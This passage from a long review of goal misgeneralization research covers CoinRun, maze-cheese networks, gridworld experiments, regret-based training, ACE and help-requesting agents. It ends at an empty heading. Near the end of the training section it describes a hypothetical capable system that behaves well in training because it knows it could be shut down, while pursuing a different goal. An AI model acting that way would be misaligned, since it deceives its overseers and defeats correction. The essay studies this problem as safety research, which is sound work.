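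The actor and critic can disagree because the agent chooses its moves without using the critic. In the training levels, moving right also brought the agent closer to the wall, so the disagreement didn't affect the reward. This makes it hard to say what the agent's goal is. It also matters for correcting a goal, since an actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the true value of each situation, as Langosco and colleagues point out.

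### Whether CoinRun networks register the coin

Before these experiments, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun in *Understanding RL Vision*. They found features that responded to particular objects and traced how these affected the critic's estimates. One feature appeared to detect coins, and the coin seemed to raise the estimate. When jbkjr and Langosco put the same published network into levels with moved coins, it ran past the coins, as their own agent had. In those levels the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. Several features responded to coins in combination with saws or colored ground, but none detected coins independently of their surroundings.

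jbkjr and Langosco called these results somewhat inconclusive, and Jacob Hilton gave further reasons for caution in a comment on their post. The network had trained on an older version of CoinRun with slightly different graphics, so the test images were more unfamiliar than they had realized. The method also illustrates each feature with the images that activate it most, and these may nearly all contain coins even if the feature gives coins only a small weight. What the comparison does show is that an apparent coin detector in training levels is no guarantee that a network will go for the coin.

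More recent evidence suggests that a CoinRun agent may lose track of the coin altogether. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a standard agent, then used levels with randomly placed coins to train a separate controller that decided at each step whether the agent or an expert would move. A version of the controller that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. A version that received only the activity in the agent's next-to-last layer called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges.

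Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because many coins in their levels were on ledges, so a controller could do well by calling for help at ledges and ignoring coins. An earlier layer might also register the coin without passing the information on. But if Trinh and colleagues are right, it would be misleading to say that this agent prefers the end of the level to the coin, because the information it acts on would not include the coin, and it could hardly conclude that the coin was what mattered.

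### Two targets in a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that a maze network contained a representation of the cheese, its intended target, and that they could use this representation to steer the network. The network was a close relative of the agent that always went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, placing the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right corner. The region was 1 by 1 for the first network, 2 by 2 for the second, and so on. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with a 5-by-5 region.

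This network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. The researchers tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the two places separated. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three measures of distance, they could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network's choice therefore depended partly on the layout, which they interpret as the pursuit of different goals in different contexts.

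The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after controlling for the number of steps to reach it. Only the number of steps should matter to a planner that wanted cheese, because the mouse cannot walk through walls. It looks more as if seeing cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it.

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's position. To test whether these channels affected behavior, they replaced their values with values recorded in another maze. The network's most probable move at the point where the routes separated changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had cheese in a different position, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same position.

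They could also redirect the mouse by changing one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer. Raising a number in a cheese-tracking channel often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. The method worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Even changing all 11 channels was less effective than moving the cheese itself, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

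In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made it much less likely to head for the cheese, though adding it had no effect. A similar adjustment for the corner made the network more likely to go there, and the two adjustments didn't interfere with each other when combined. This suggests two partly separate influences on the mouse's movement, which makes "the agent learned the wrong goal" too simple a description of this network.

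These experiments give "goal" a firmer meaning than the behavioral definitions do. The network represents a place, and changing that representation changes where the mouse goes. The network also represented the cheese, the intended target, but the mouse still went to the corner in some mazes. Representing the right target is therefore not enough for the agent to correct itself. It would also need a mechanism that favored the cheese over the corner because the designers intended it, and training did not require one.

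The finding may not extend to the network that trained with the cheese in one fixed square, since tracking the cheese would have done little to increase its reward in training. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks in a few individual mazes. With the cheese removed from one maze, the network's probability of moving up, towards the corner, was still above 80%. This fits a learned preference for the corner, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only a handful of mazes.

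None of this shows that the networks search through plans and choose the best, an ability that researchers call mesa-optimization when it arises from training. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate it and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. Other small networks may come closer. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports information about future moves in the internal activity of a network with memory that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. A network that represents a plan has something it could check before acting, but it would still need a standard to check the plan against.

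### The objection that these are failures of capability

One could accept all these findings and still deny that any of the agents has a wrong goal. On this view, the CoinRun agent either never learned to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place or cannot adapt when its environment changes. Both would be limits on its ability, and calling them a wrong goal would only make them sound more sinister.

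Langosco and colleagues' definition answers part of this question. An agent that has lost its skill should behave like the wandering trajectory in the grid, which no goal explains well, whereas one that travels efficiently to the wrong place has kept its skill. But the definition doesn't depend on whether the agent could have reached the right place. An agent that couldn't see coins at all would still meet it if it earned a low reward and moved purposefully towards something else.

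Shah and colleagues added their capability requirement to exclude such cases. Whether it excludes the CoinRun agent depends on how easily the agent could be tuned to go for relocated coins. The agent already gets past the obstacles, so this should take much less training than training a new agent from scratch. But if Trinh and colleagues are right that the agent's internal state omits the coin, the tuning would have to teach it to detect coins as well as approach them. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and it sets no precise limit on how much tuning is allowed.

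The complaint about adaptation is harder to answer by appealing to the two definitions, because it uses "capability" in a wider sense. In both definitions, the word refers to the skills needed to carry out a task, such as finding a route. If capability also includes working out what the designers wanted and switching to it, then every case of goal misgeneralization is a failure of capability. Those who expect a general intelligence to correct its goals could adopt this wider sense, but they would still need to show that a general intelligence would both detect its mistaken goal and revise it.

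### Goals and skills in the same weights

Beren Millidge (2023) argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that an agent's skill and goal are separate parts in only one kind of system, a fully model-based planner. Such a system has a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks those consequences, and a planner that picks the best action, so one could replace the reward function and leave the rest alone. In model-free reinforcement learning, which includes PPO, training directly adjusts a network to produce actions or value estimates. What the network learns for one reward may be of little use for another, and it may never learn information that was irrelevant to the original reward.

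Engineers accept this loss of flexibility because planning every step from scratch takes a lot of computation. The CoinRun agent may be an example of this loss, if it failed to represent the coin because it could earn the full reward without doing so. Langosco and colleagues roughly equate an agent's capabilities with understanding how the environment works, and its goals with understanding the reward. Their definition draws this distinction in an observer's description of the agent and doesn't require the network itself to be divided the same way.

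Millidge distinguishes two versions of orthogonality. "Orthogonality in design" means people could build an AI to pursue any goal, and "orthogonality at runtime" means a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. The essay disputes only the runtime version. The distinction was originally in a footnote, and Millidge moved it into the main text after a reader objected that the design version was the core of the thesis.

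Bostrom's thesis is about which agents could be designed, so it doesn't require any agent to keep its goal in a replaceable part. The CoinRun experiments support it in a very narrow domain, because networks of the same design can learn either to move right or to go for the coin, depending on their training levels. But the experiments don't show a fixed intelligence that could be given different goals. Much of the standard agent's skill is in moving right safely, which is also what we call its goal. So anyone who cites CoinRun as a case of high competence joined to an arbitrary goal claims more than the experiments show.

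The separation between an agent's skill and its goal is a matter of degree, as Millidge acknowledges. Mini and colleagues redirected a model-free maze network by changing one number, so the network could use some of its maze-solving ability to reach other places. The redirection worked only partially, which suggests that the network's skill was still tied to its usual destination.

More general agents may need a clearer separation between what they know about the world and what they pursue. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can generalize across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. The model must become more accurate as the agent improves or takes on more complex goals. The theorem does not cover the CoinRun agent, which pursues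 only one target, so that agent's apparent failure to represent the coin is a poor guide to what a general agent would fail to represent. A general agent would be better able to detect that the coin was no longer at the end of the level, but its predictive model would not by itself give it a reason to prefer the coin.

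## How training determines which target is learned

General-purpose AI systems learn from far more varied situations than the CoinRun agent did, whose 100,000 training levels all had the coin in the same place. A critic could reasonably say that narrow training caused the failure and broad training would remove it. Several groups have tested this on small agents by changing how much the training levels vary and checking which target the agents pursue.

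Varied training is also one of Langosco and colleagues' two conditions for goal misgeneralization, along with a proxy that later stops matching the intended objective. An agent that trains on too few situations tends to memorize sequences of moves, so it can't act competently when the environment changes. Which features vary matters more than how many levels there are, because varying the layout builds the skill that goal misgeneralization requires, while varying the coin's position separates the proxy from the intended objective.

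### Why a proxy can win

When the training levels don't separate a proxy from the intended objective, which one the agent learns depends largely on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to have an advantage for two reasons. A proxy may rely on simpler features, or on features that the network is biased toward. In CoinRun, "right" is the same direction in every level, whereas the network would have to learn to tell a coin from saws, enemies and scenery. A proxy may also be denser, so the agent reaches it more often and gets more frequent feedback. For example, an agent may collect keys more often than it opens chests.

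In earlier research, agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy reward instead. For such agents, training on a proxy can better achieve what the designers want, as long as the environment stays the same.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a forum post, offers a geometric argument for why training might select simple goals. A network with only three parameters can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. The networks that produce a given behavior form a surface if the behavior requires one parameter to have a particular value, but only a line if it requires two parameters to have particular values. Training that starts from a random point is more likely to reach the surface than the line. By this reasoning, an agent should be more likely to learn "go to the end of the level" than "pick up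 the coin and go to the end", because the first goal places fewer demands on the parameters. The post reports no experiments, and it is unclear how to count the demands that a goal places on a network with millions of parameters.

A reader of the post suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. An experiment by Shah and colleagues is compatible with both ideas. Their agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. It first learned to chop whatever it could reach, which cleared most of the environments. It learned to leave enough trees standing only after a long period with almost no reward. Indiscriminate chopping was both the simpler behavior and the first to earn reward.

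### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different proportions of the training levels, to see how much variety it takes to correct the failure. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher proportions reduced it further. The randomized levels may have strengthened the slight influence the coin already had on the original agent.

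The altered 2% of levels can determine which target the agent learns because, in the other 98%, it earns full reward whether it goes for the coin or the proxy. The choice of target affects reward only in the altered levels, where going for the coin consistently earns more.

These agents had already trained on levels with randomly placed coins, so the test no longer shows how they would behave in an unfamiliar kind of level. Shah and colleagues ran a harder test in their replication. They trained agents with the coin's position varied only within the rightmost 20% of the level, then tested them with the coin placed anywhere. The agents generalized correctly, even to positions they had not seen in training.

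The maze agent needed much more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues' agents did better in ordinary mazes as the corner region where the cheese could appear during training grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the exact corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

The layout of the two games may explain part of the difference. An agent might learn only a partly corrected habit of heading for the usual place and taking the reward object if it is nearby. This works in nearly every CoinRun level, because the way to the right-hand end usually passes close to the coin. In a maze, it can fail because the cheese may be far from the route to the corner. If this is right, good results with relocated coins don't prove that an agent is no longer drawn to the end of the level.

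### Training for longer

Shah and colleagues found another form of the failure in a game they call Monster Gridworld. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Each apple is worth 1 point. Monsters chase the agent, and it loses a point if one catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

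The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on the shortest episodes rarely saw a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

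The 25-step agents collected more apples and fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so their target was somewhere between the intended one and the proxy. Their training also contained evidence that distinguished the two targets, since apples earned points and shields never did. But an agent that overvalued shields lost little reward in 25 steps, so the training signal against overvaluing them was weak.

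The agents created the unfamiliar situation themselves by destroying the monsters, so they needed experience of what happens afterward. Varying the layout of the grid would not have fixed the problem.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

In Monster Gridworld and the coin experiments, agents keep pursuing the proxy when training rarely or never includes situations that would expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalized this observation in two theorems about what training should aim for.

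Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average reward over the training levels. Suppose that a fraction α of these levels are distinguishing, meaning that a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short of the best possible true reward by more than some amount C. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing, like the mazes with the cheese in the corner. Scale the rewards so that the total for a level is always between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. If V* is the best possible average, the proxy policy's average is at least

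V* − α.

In practice, training stops at a policy within some ε of the best one. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is good enough to be the result. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and training gets within 2% of the maximum average reward, that reward is consistent with such a policy. The same policy can do very badly if most of the levels the agent meets after training are distinguishing. The theorem shows only that training may produce such a policy, and whether it does depends on the network's inductive biases.

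The alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the policy actually earns there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where θ is the level, π is the policy, and the maximum is over all policies π′. One can picture the training as a game in which an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to do better in them. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner.

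A policy that can observe the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within ε of this minimum, the policy's regret is at most ε in every level, no matter how rarely that level came up in training. Its average regret is therefore also at most ε in any later mixture of those levels.

This guarantee requires that the distinguishing levels are available for training and that the reward in them is correct. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that anyone knows what the proxy is. The guarantee applies even if the designers never thought of the corner as a possible target, as long as their level generator sometimes puts the cheese elsewhere.

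They tested the idea in three grid games, varying the proportion of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also ran training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. Two of the games were versions of the cheese maze and keys-and-chests. In the third, the cheese lay on a dish during most of training, so the agent could learn to go to the dish instead. With ordinary training, the agents misgeneralized in the first two games until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and Langosco and colleagues did not test a smaller share in that game.

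The regret-based methods usually worked when distinguishing levels were much rarer. One kept a collection of levels where the agent's estimated regret was high and trained on them repeatedly. Another also made small random edits to those levels. In the cheese maze, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. When the editing method had the exact best score for each level, it worked in all three games at every proportion above zero. With no distinguishing levels, it could succeed only if its edits created some.

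In practice, the best possible score in a level is unknown during training, so a more realistic version of the method estimated it from the highest score the agent had achieved there. This estimate failed in keys-and-chests, where the editing method did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom gets a high score there by luck. If it has never done well in a level, its estimated regret is low, so the adversary tends not to choose that level and the method can miss the failures it is supposed to find.

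### Early targets in later training

The agents described so far trained on one task. Large AI systems usually go through several stages of training, and a target learned in an early stage might persist through the later ones. Brown and Young studied this by training agents to reach one object in a maze and then, in many cases, a different object.

They began with 12 agents, one for each combination of three colors and four shapes. They then trained a separate copy of each agent on each red or black object, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 in all. To find out which objects an agent preferred, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first in each of 100 attempts. They did this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a color or shape that no agent had trained to reach.

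For their work on prediction, they added agents that had trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze, making 298 in total. The scores that they fitted to each agent's choices put the probability of choosing object A over object B at

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

where s_A and s_B are the two objects' scores. Their accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting, 89.73% without near-ties, measures how consistent the preferences were. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them from the training, which is a separate question.

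The preferences depended on the whole training history. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened learning about the second object's other feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the result considerably for pairs of objects that shared a feature.

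Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers. An object has a list of features φ, with a 1 for its color, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else. The agent's value for the object is

v = φ · Sw,

where S is a grid of numbers, shared by all the agents, that describes how readily they learn about each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. The probability that the agent reaches an object when there is no other in the maze is 1/(1 + e^−v).

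Each stage of simulated training adjusts w until the value of the current goal reaches a fixed level, 1/τ, which is about 1.43 at the fitted τ of 0.698. If the agent already values red, the value of a red cross starts partway to that level, so the agent has less left to learn about crosses. This resembles blocking, an effect psychologists know from animal conditioning.

The numbers that Brown and Young fitted make it possible to work through the example of the red diamond and the red cross. If all values start at zero and each stage runs to completion, the model gives the following values:

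| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

In the last row, red and cross add up to 1.43, as the second stage requires, but most of the value comes from red. The value of diamonds has hardly fallen, although the second stage gave no reward for reaching one.

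The model predicted with 87.71% accuracy which of two objects an agent would choose more often, using only the agent's training history. Accuracy was 79.03% when Brown and Young left out attempts in which the agent reached neither object. They calculated both figures on the agents they had used to fit the model, but its average error was only slightly larger for training histories it had not been fitted to. A version that used only the last stage of training was 77.28% accurate on the first measure. One that used both stages but not their order was 87.10% accurate, so order made only a small difference overall.

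Early targets persisted in the experiments with the 108 agents, but the second stage of training never put the old object in the maze with the new one. An agent that still favored blue diamonds lost no reward, so training did nothing to remove the preference. The persistence therefore doesn't show that early targets resist correction. It does suggest that adding a correct stage at the end of training isn't enough to erase an earlier proxy, unless that stage includes situations where an agent that follows the proxy lowers its reward.

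Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one training algorithm. This calls for caution because the random seed alone can affect what an agent prefers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, and found a few with very unusual preferences. Only one, for example, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A model of how training usually shapes preferences could be accurate on average and still fail to predict an agent like this.

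### Shape in one maze, color in another

Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than color, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent favored color, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known tendency of convolutional networks, which process images by scanning them with small filters. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, so this tendency alone can't explain why the results differ.

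The images are a more likely explanation. Brown and Young drew each object on a square of 16 by 16 pixels, large enough for the agent to tell a cross from a ring. In the larger mazes of the original experiment, a thin line could disappear. The colors also differed, since Brown and Young's red, blue and green each appear in only one of the agent's color grids, while yellow appears in two. With textured backgrounds, Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents treated red and green lines quite differently, but much of that difference went away when the background was black.

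Nobody has changed these details one at a time to find out which one reverses the preference. Agents may also have no general preference for shape or color. Crosses had by far the strongest influence on Brown and Young's agents, and black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but the one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. The target an agent learns can thus depend on how an image is drawn and encoded, which designers are unlikely to consider part of specifying a goal.

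### What broader training leaves unresolved

In all these games, the agents did better when their training included enough situations in which the proxy and the intended objective called for different behavior. This somewhat supports Thorstad's expectation that broader training will make misgeneralization less likely. It also weakens any argument that generalizes directly from the original CoinRun agent to a system with much more varied training.

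But someone or something has to supply the right situations. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had set up the ambiguity on purpose. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate every relevant kind of variety, and point out that designers often fail to do so even in image classification. One skin cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. A system that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays was influenced by which hospital had taken the image.

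For a system that acts in the wider world, many more conditions stay fixed during training. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the availability of cheap, clean water in developed countries. A target that depends on one of these conditions could look correct for as long as the condition holds. Minimax regret would reduce the need to foresee such problems, since an adversary could find a situation that exposes the proxy without anyone naming it first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will also make better adversaries. The training environment would still have to be able to represent a war or a water shortage, and the designers would need a reward that was correct in those conditions.

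Greater intelligence could also create an ambiguity that more varied training would not resolve. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems, one that does what its designers intended and another that has a different goal but knows that they may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave identically in training, so the reward does not favor the first. This hypothetical example assumes that the second system already has its unintended goal and understands its own situation. A CoinRun agent could not behave this way because it does not know that it is being trained. If a more general system did, adding training levels would not expose its goal, since it would behave well in those too.

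## Small agents that were given the means to notice

The CoinRun agent runs past the coin with nothing in its input to indicate that it has made a mistake. Researchers have studied other small agents that were better equipped to notice one. One receives its own reward as an input, and another never stops training. Others have added mechanisms for comparing possible goals, asking for help or rejecting targets. None comes close to general intelligence, but together they help show what an agent needs, besides evidence of a mistake, before it changes its behavior.

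### An agent that could observe its penalties

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained an agent to learn by watching a companion. This is the agent that got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down. It moves through a simulated landscape of hills and obstacles and earns reward by visiting colored spheres in a particular cyclic order, either forwards or backwards. The order changes each episode, and the agent has to discover it. In training, a scripted bot that knew the order often showed the way. The bot disappeared at unpredictable moments, so the agent also learned to remember the route.

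The agent gets 1 point for the first sphere it enters and 1 for each correct sphere after that. It loses a point for entering a wrong one, and must then continue as if that sphere were its first. If it visits k spheres and every one after the first is wrong, its total is

1 − (k − 1) = 2 − k,

or −18 after 20 spheres. The agent receives its past reward as part of its input, and its network has a memory, so it has the information it needs to tell that a route is failing.

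Shah and colleagues tested the agent with five spheres and three kinds of partner. Paired with the expert bot, it did about as well as the expert. Paired with an "anti-expert", which always went to an incorrect next sphere, it followed its partner and scored far worse than a random policy, which usually earns 0 or 1, as does doing nothing. The agent also followed the third partner, which moved randomly.

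Researchers set out to produce the failure with the relocated coin, but this one emerged from the earlier work on learning from a companion, as *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) explains. It is therefore slightly better evidence that goal misgeneralization can arise unprompted, although somebody still had to supply a misleading partner to reveal it.

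The agent's training helps explain why the penalties made no difference. Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that it had met only near-perfect experts. If it was penalized while an expert was present, the likely cause was its own clumsiness, such as running into the wrong sphere on the way to the right one, and the best response was to go on following. In Bayesian terms, the odds that a partner is unreliable, after a penalty, are

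prior odds × (probability of the penalty if unreliable / probability of the penalty if reliable).

Training gave the agent no reason to treat the prior odds as anything but zero, and no number of penalties can raise odds that start at zero. A policy that was optimal in training could therefore ignore the penalties. The agent's input included the reward, so the evidence was available, but training gave the agent no incentive to use it to revise those odds.

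A critic could object that the agent may have kept following the anti-expert because it had no way to find the correct order. It could not solve the task in a test without a bot, and a random guess at the order of five spheres is right only one time in 12. It could still have limited its losses by standing still, but that would not have achieved the intended objective.

In another of Bhoopchand and colleagues' tests, the bot showed the correct route for the first half of an episode and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent followed it. In a matching episode where the bot disappeared halfway through instead, the agent continued along the correct route from memory and earned points by doing so. These are individual episodes, not averages, but they make it unlikely that the agent followed the bot onto the incorrect route because it lacked the ability to continue correctly.

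Agents of this kind can learn to make use of their rewards. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained one in a small, flat world with four spheres and no obstacles, it first learned to follow the bot, then to remember the route, and finally to do without the bot. In this last phase it tried possible orders, found the correct one and then followed it more efficiently than the bot did. The researchers saw this experimentation develop only in agents that had first learned from a companion. Their best imitator never reached this phase, because its training worlds became harder as it improved, so following the bot continued to earn reward. What an agent does with evidence of error can thus depend on whether training rewarded it for using that evidence. An agent that can find the order alone might still follow a misleading bot, but it would at least have an alternative.

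### Felling every tree

In the tree-chopping game, which Shah and colleagues call Tree Gridworld, the agent's input is a picture of the grid and does not include its reward. But its training never stops, so the reward continues to change its policy. The grid measures 10 by 10 squares and starts with 10 trees, each worth 1 point when the agent chops it down. If n trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears at a given step is

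0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11,

with a minimum of one in a million. A new tree therefore appears about every three or four steps when nine are standing, and about every 12 steps when only one is. Once the last tree has gone, the average wait is a million steps. One policy learned from 256 copies of the grid at once, so even if all of them were bare, a tree would appear in one of them every 4,000 steps or so.

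Shah and colleagues measured the agent's readiness to chop on a scale where 0 meant moving at random and 1 meant chopping as fast as possible. Around the time the agent's reward first peaked, its score was clearly above zero even with one to three trees left. It stopped seeking the last few trees only after it had cleared most of the grids and gone a long time with almost no reward. By the end, its score was close to zero with up to six trees standing and rose sharply from seven upwards. Most grids then held between six and nine trees.

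This was arguably a success, since the agent reached the intended behavior after a single disaster. But the training algorithm made the correction, using the same reward as before, and the experiment gives no sign that the agent worked out what had gone wrong. The correction also depended on a few trees growing back. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the agent cleared the grid and never recovered, because no trees were left to earn reward from.

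Continual training therefore doesn't remove the gap between training and testing. Everything the agent has done so far is its training, and what it meets next may be unlike any of it. As in Monster Gridworld, the agent created the unfamiliar situation through its own competence. While it was still bad at chopping, getting better always earned it more reward, and nothing in its experience distinguished chopping sustainably from chopping as fast as possible.

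Greater capability would probably help here. An agent that understood how trees regrow could foresee the collapse, and if it wanted to chop as many trees as possible over the long run, it would have a reason to spare the last few. But it would have no such reason if its final goal was to chop down whatever trees it could see.

### Two reward functions and one bit

For CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that could detect when its training data fit more than one goal. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), looks for different reward functions that all fit the training data. It is one of several "diversification" methods, which train multiple models on the same data while pushing them to rely on different features. One earlier method of this kind requires the models to agree on the training examples but penalizes them for making similar predictions about new,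 unlabeled ones. Because ACE is proprietary, the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not the algorithm itself.

The agent first trained in ordinary CoinRun levels, where it collected examples of situations that did and did not earn reward. It then explored 50 levels with relocated coins, moving mainly to the right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each without any reward information. ACE compared these recordings with the training examples and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

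To find out which reward function was correct, the agent could show a person two images, each scoring highly on one of the two candidates. The person would give the agent one bit of information by picking the image that showed what the designers wanted. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the altered levels, using the chosen function as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" version that maximized the average of the two functions without a human answer.

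| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

ACE's advantage over random rightward movement is 16.20 percentage points, more than four times the standard agent's 3.63. The comparison is not quite even because ACE, unlike the standard agent, had explored and trained in levels of the altered kind. The percentages also don't measure how often ACE missed the coin because it died on the way. Its behavior in individual levels is clearer evidence of a changed target. It went back for a coin it had passed, and it jumped straight to a coin near some monsters, where the standard agent stayed stuck on the left. Touching the coin ends the level, so the monsters no longer matter to an agent whose goal is the coin.

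The same rule may have held back the prudent agent. If the agent touches the coin first, the level ends before it can reach the wall. To satisfy both functions, it has to run to the wall and then return to the coin, which takes longer and exposes it to more danger. Pursuing every plausible goal at once is reasonable when the goals are compatible, but it becomes less efficient when one interferes with another.

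Shah and colleagues propose a related remedy: a system would keep track of all the functions that fit its training data and defer to people wherever those functions disagree. They warn that acting only when all the functions agree may make the system too cautious to be useful. Averaging over the functions avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on how plausible each function seemed beforehand.

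Armstrong and colleagues expect that agents will eventually choose between the candidate reward functions themselves. Since the training levels favor neither, an agent would need information from elsewhere about what people tend to want. In ACE, the person's answer changed the agent's behavior only because the designers had set up the chosen function to become its reward. An agent that already had the final goal of reaching the wall could have received the same answer and had no reason to act on it.

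### Asking for help

ACE requests an answer once, before its final training. Trinh and colleagues studied a standard CoinRun agent that could ask for help at any step while it played. Whenever it asked, an expert agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins chose its next move.

The researchers first used the agent's uncertainty about its own moves to decide when it should ask. Under one rule, it asked whenever the probability of its most likely move fell below a threshold. They tried five such measures over 1,000 levels. All five improved the agent's results, even when it asked very rarely.

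But the agent asked mostly after reaching the wall at the far right, and seldom when it came across the coin in an unusual place. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may have realized that there was no coin and that the level was not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that its training levels ended when it reached the wall, so it had little practice at choosing moves there. Either way, the uncertainty did indicate that something was wrong, but only after the agent had passed the coin.

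An agent that asked for help at random moments did significantly better than one that asked when it was uncertain, for the same number of requests. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests bring in the expert earlier, before the agent has gone past the coin. They also tried a standard method for detecting unusual inputs, applied to either the screen image or the agent's internal activity. This did about as well as asking at random. Even the version based on internal activity, which spread its requests over the whole level, showed no tendency to ask when the coin was in the middle. That fits their conclusion that the agent's internal state does not include the coin.

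In a follow-up, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand over control, in 19 environments that included grid puzzles, Procgen games and simulated robot tasks. The agent never meets the expert in training. In the test, every step under the expert's control costs

α × R̄,

where R̄ is roughly the expert's average reward per step and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how expensive help is. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task ends up with about zero. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a controller trained directly on the test conditions with the expert present.

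These scores do not distinguish an agent that needs help because it lacks skill from one that has the wrong target. The procedure for choosing among methods is better suited to detecting a lack of skill. Danesh and colleagues simulate the test in the training environment, with the trained agent as the expert and a weaker agent, trained on fewer levels, as the one that needs help. In ordinary CoinRun levels, this simulation could show that an agent is clumsy, but not that it is heading for the wall instead of the coin.

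### Rejecting targets that cannot be reached

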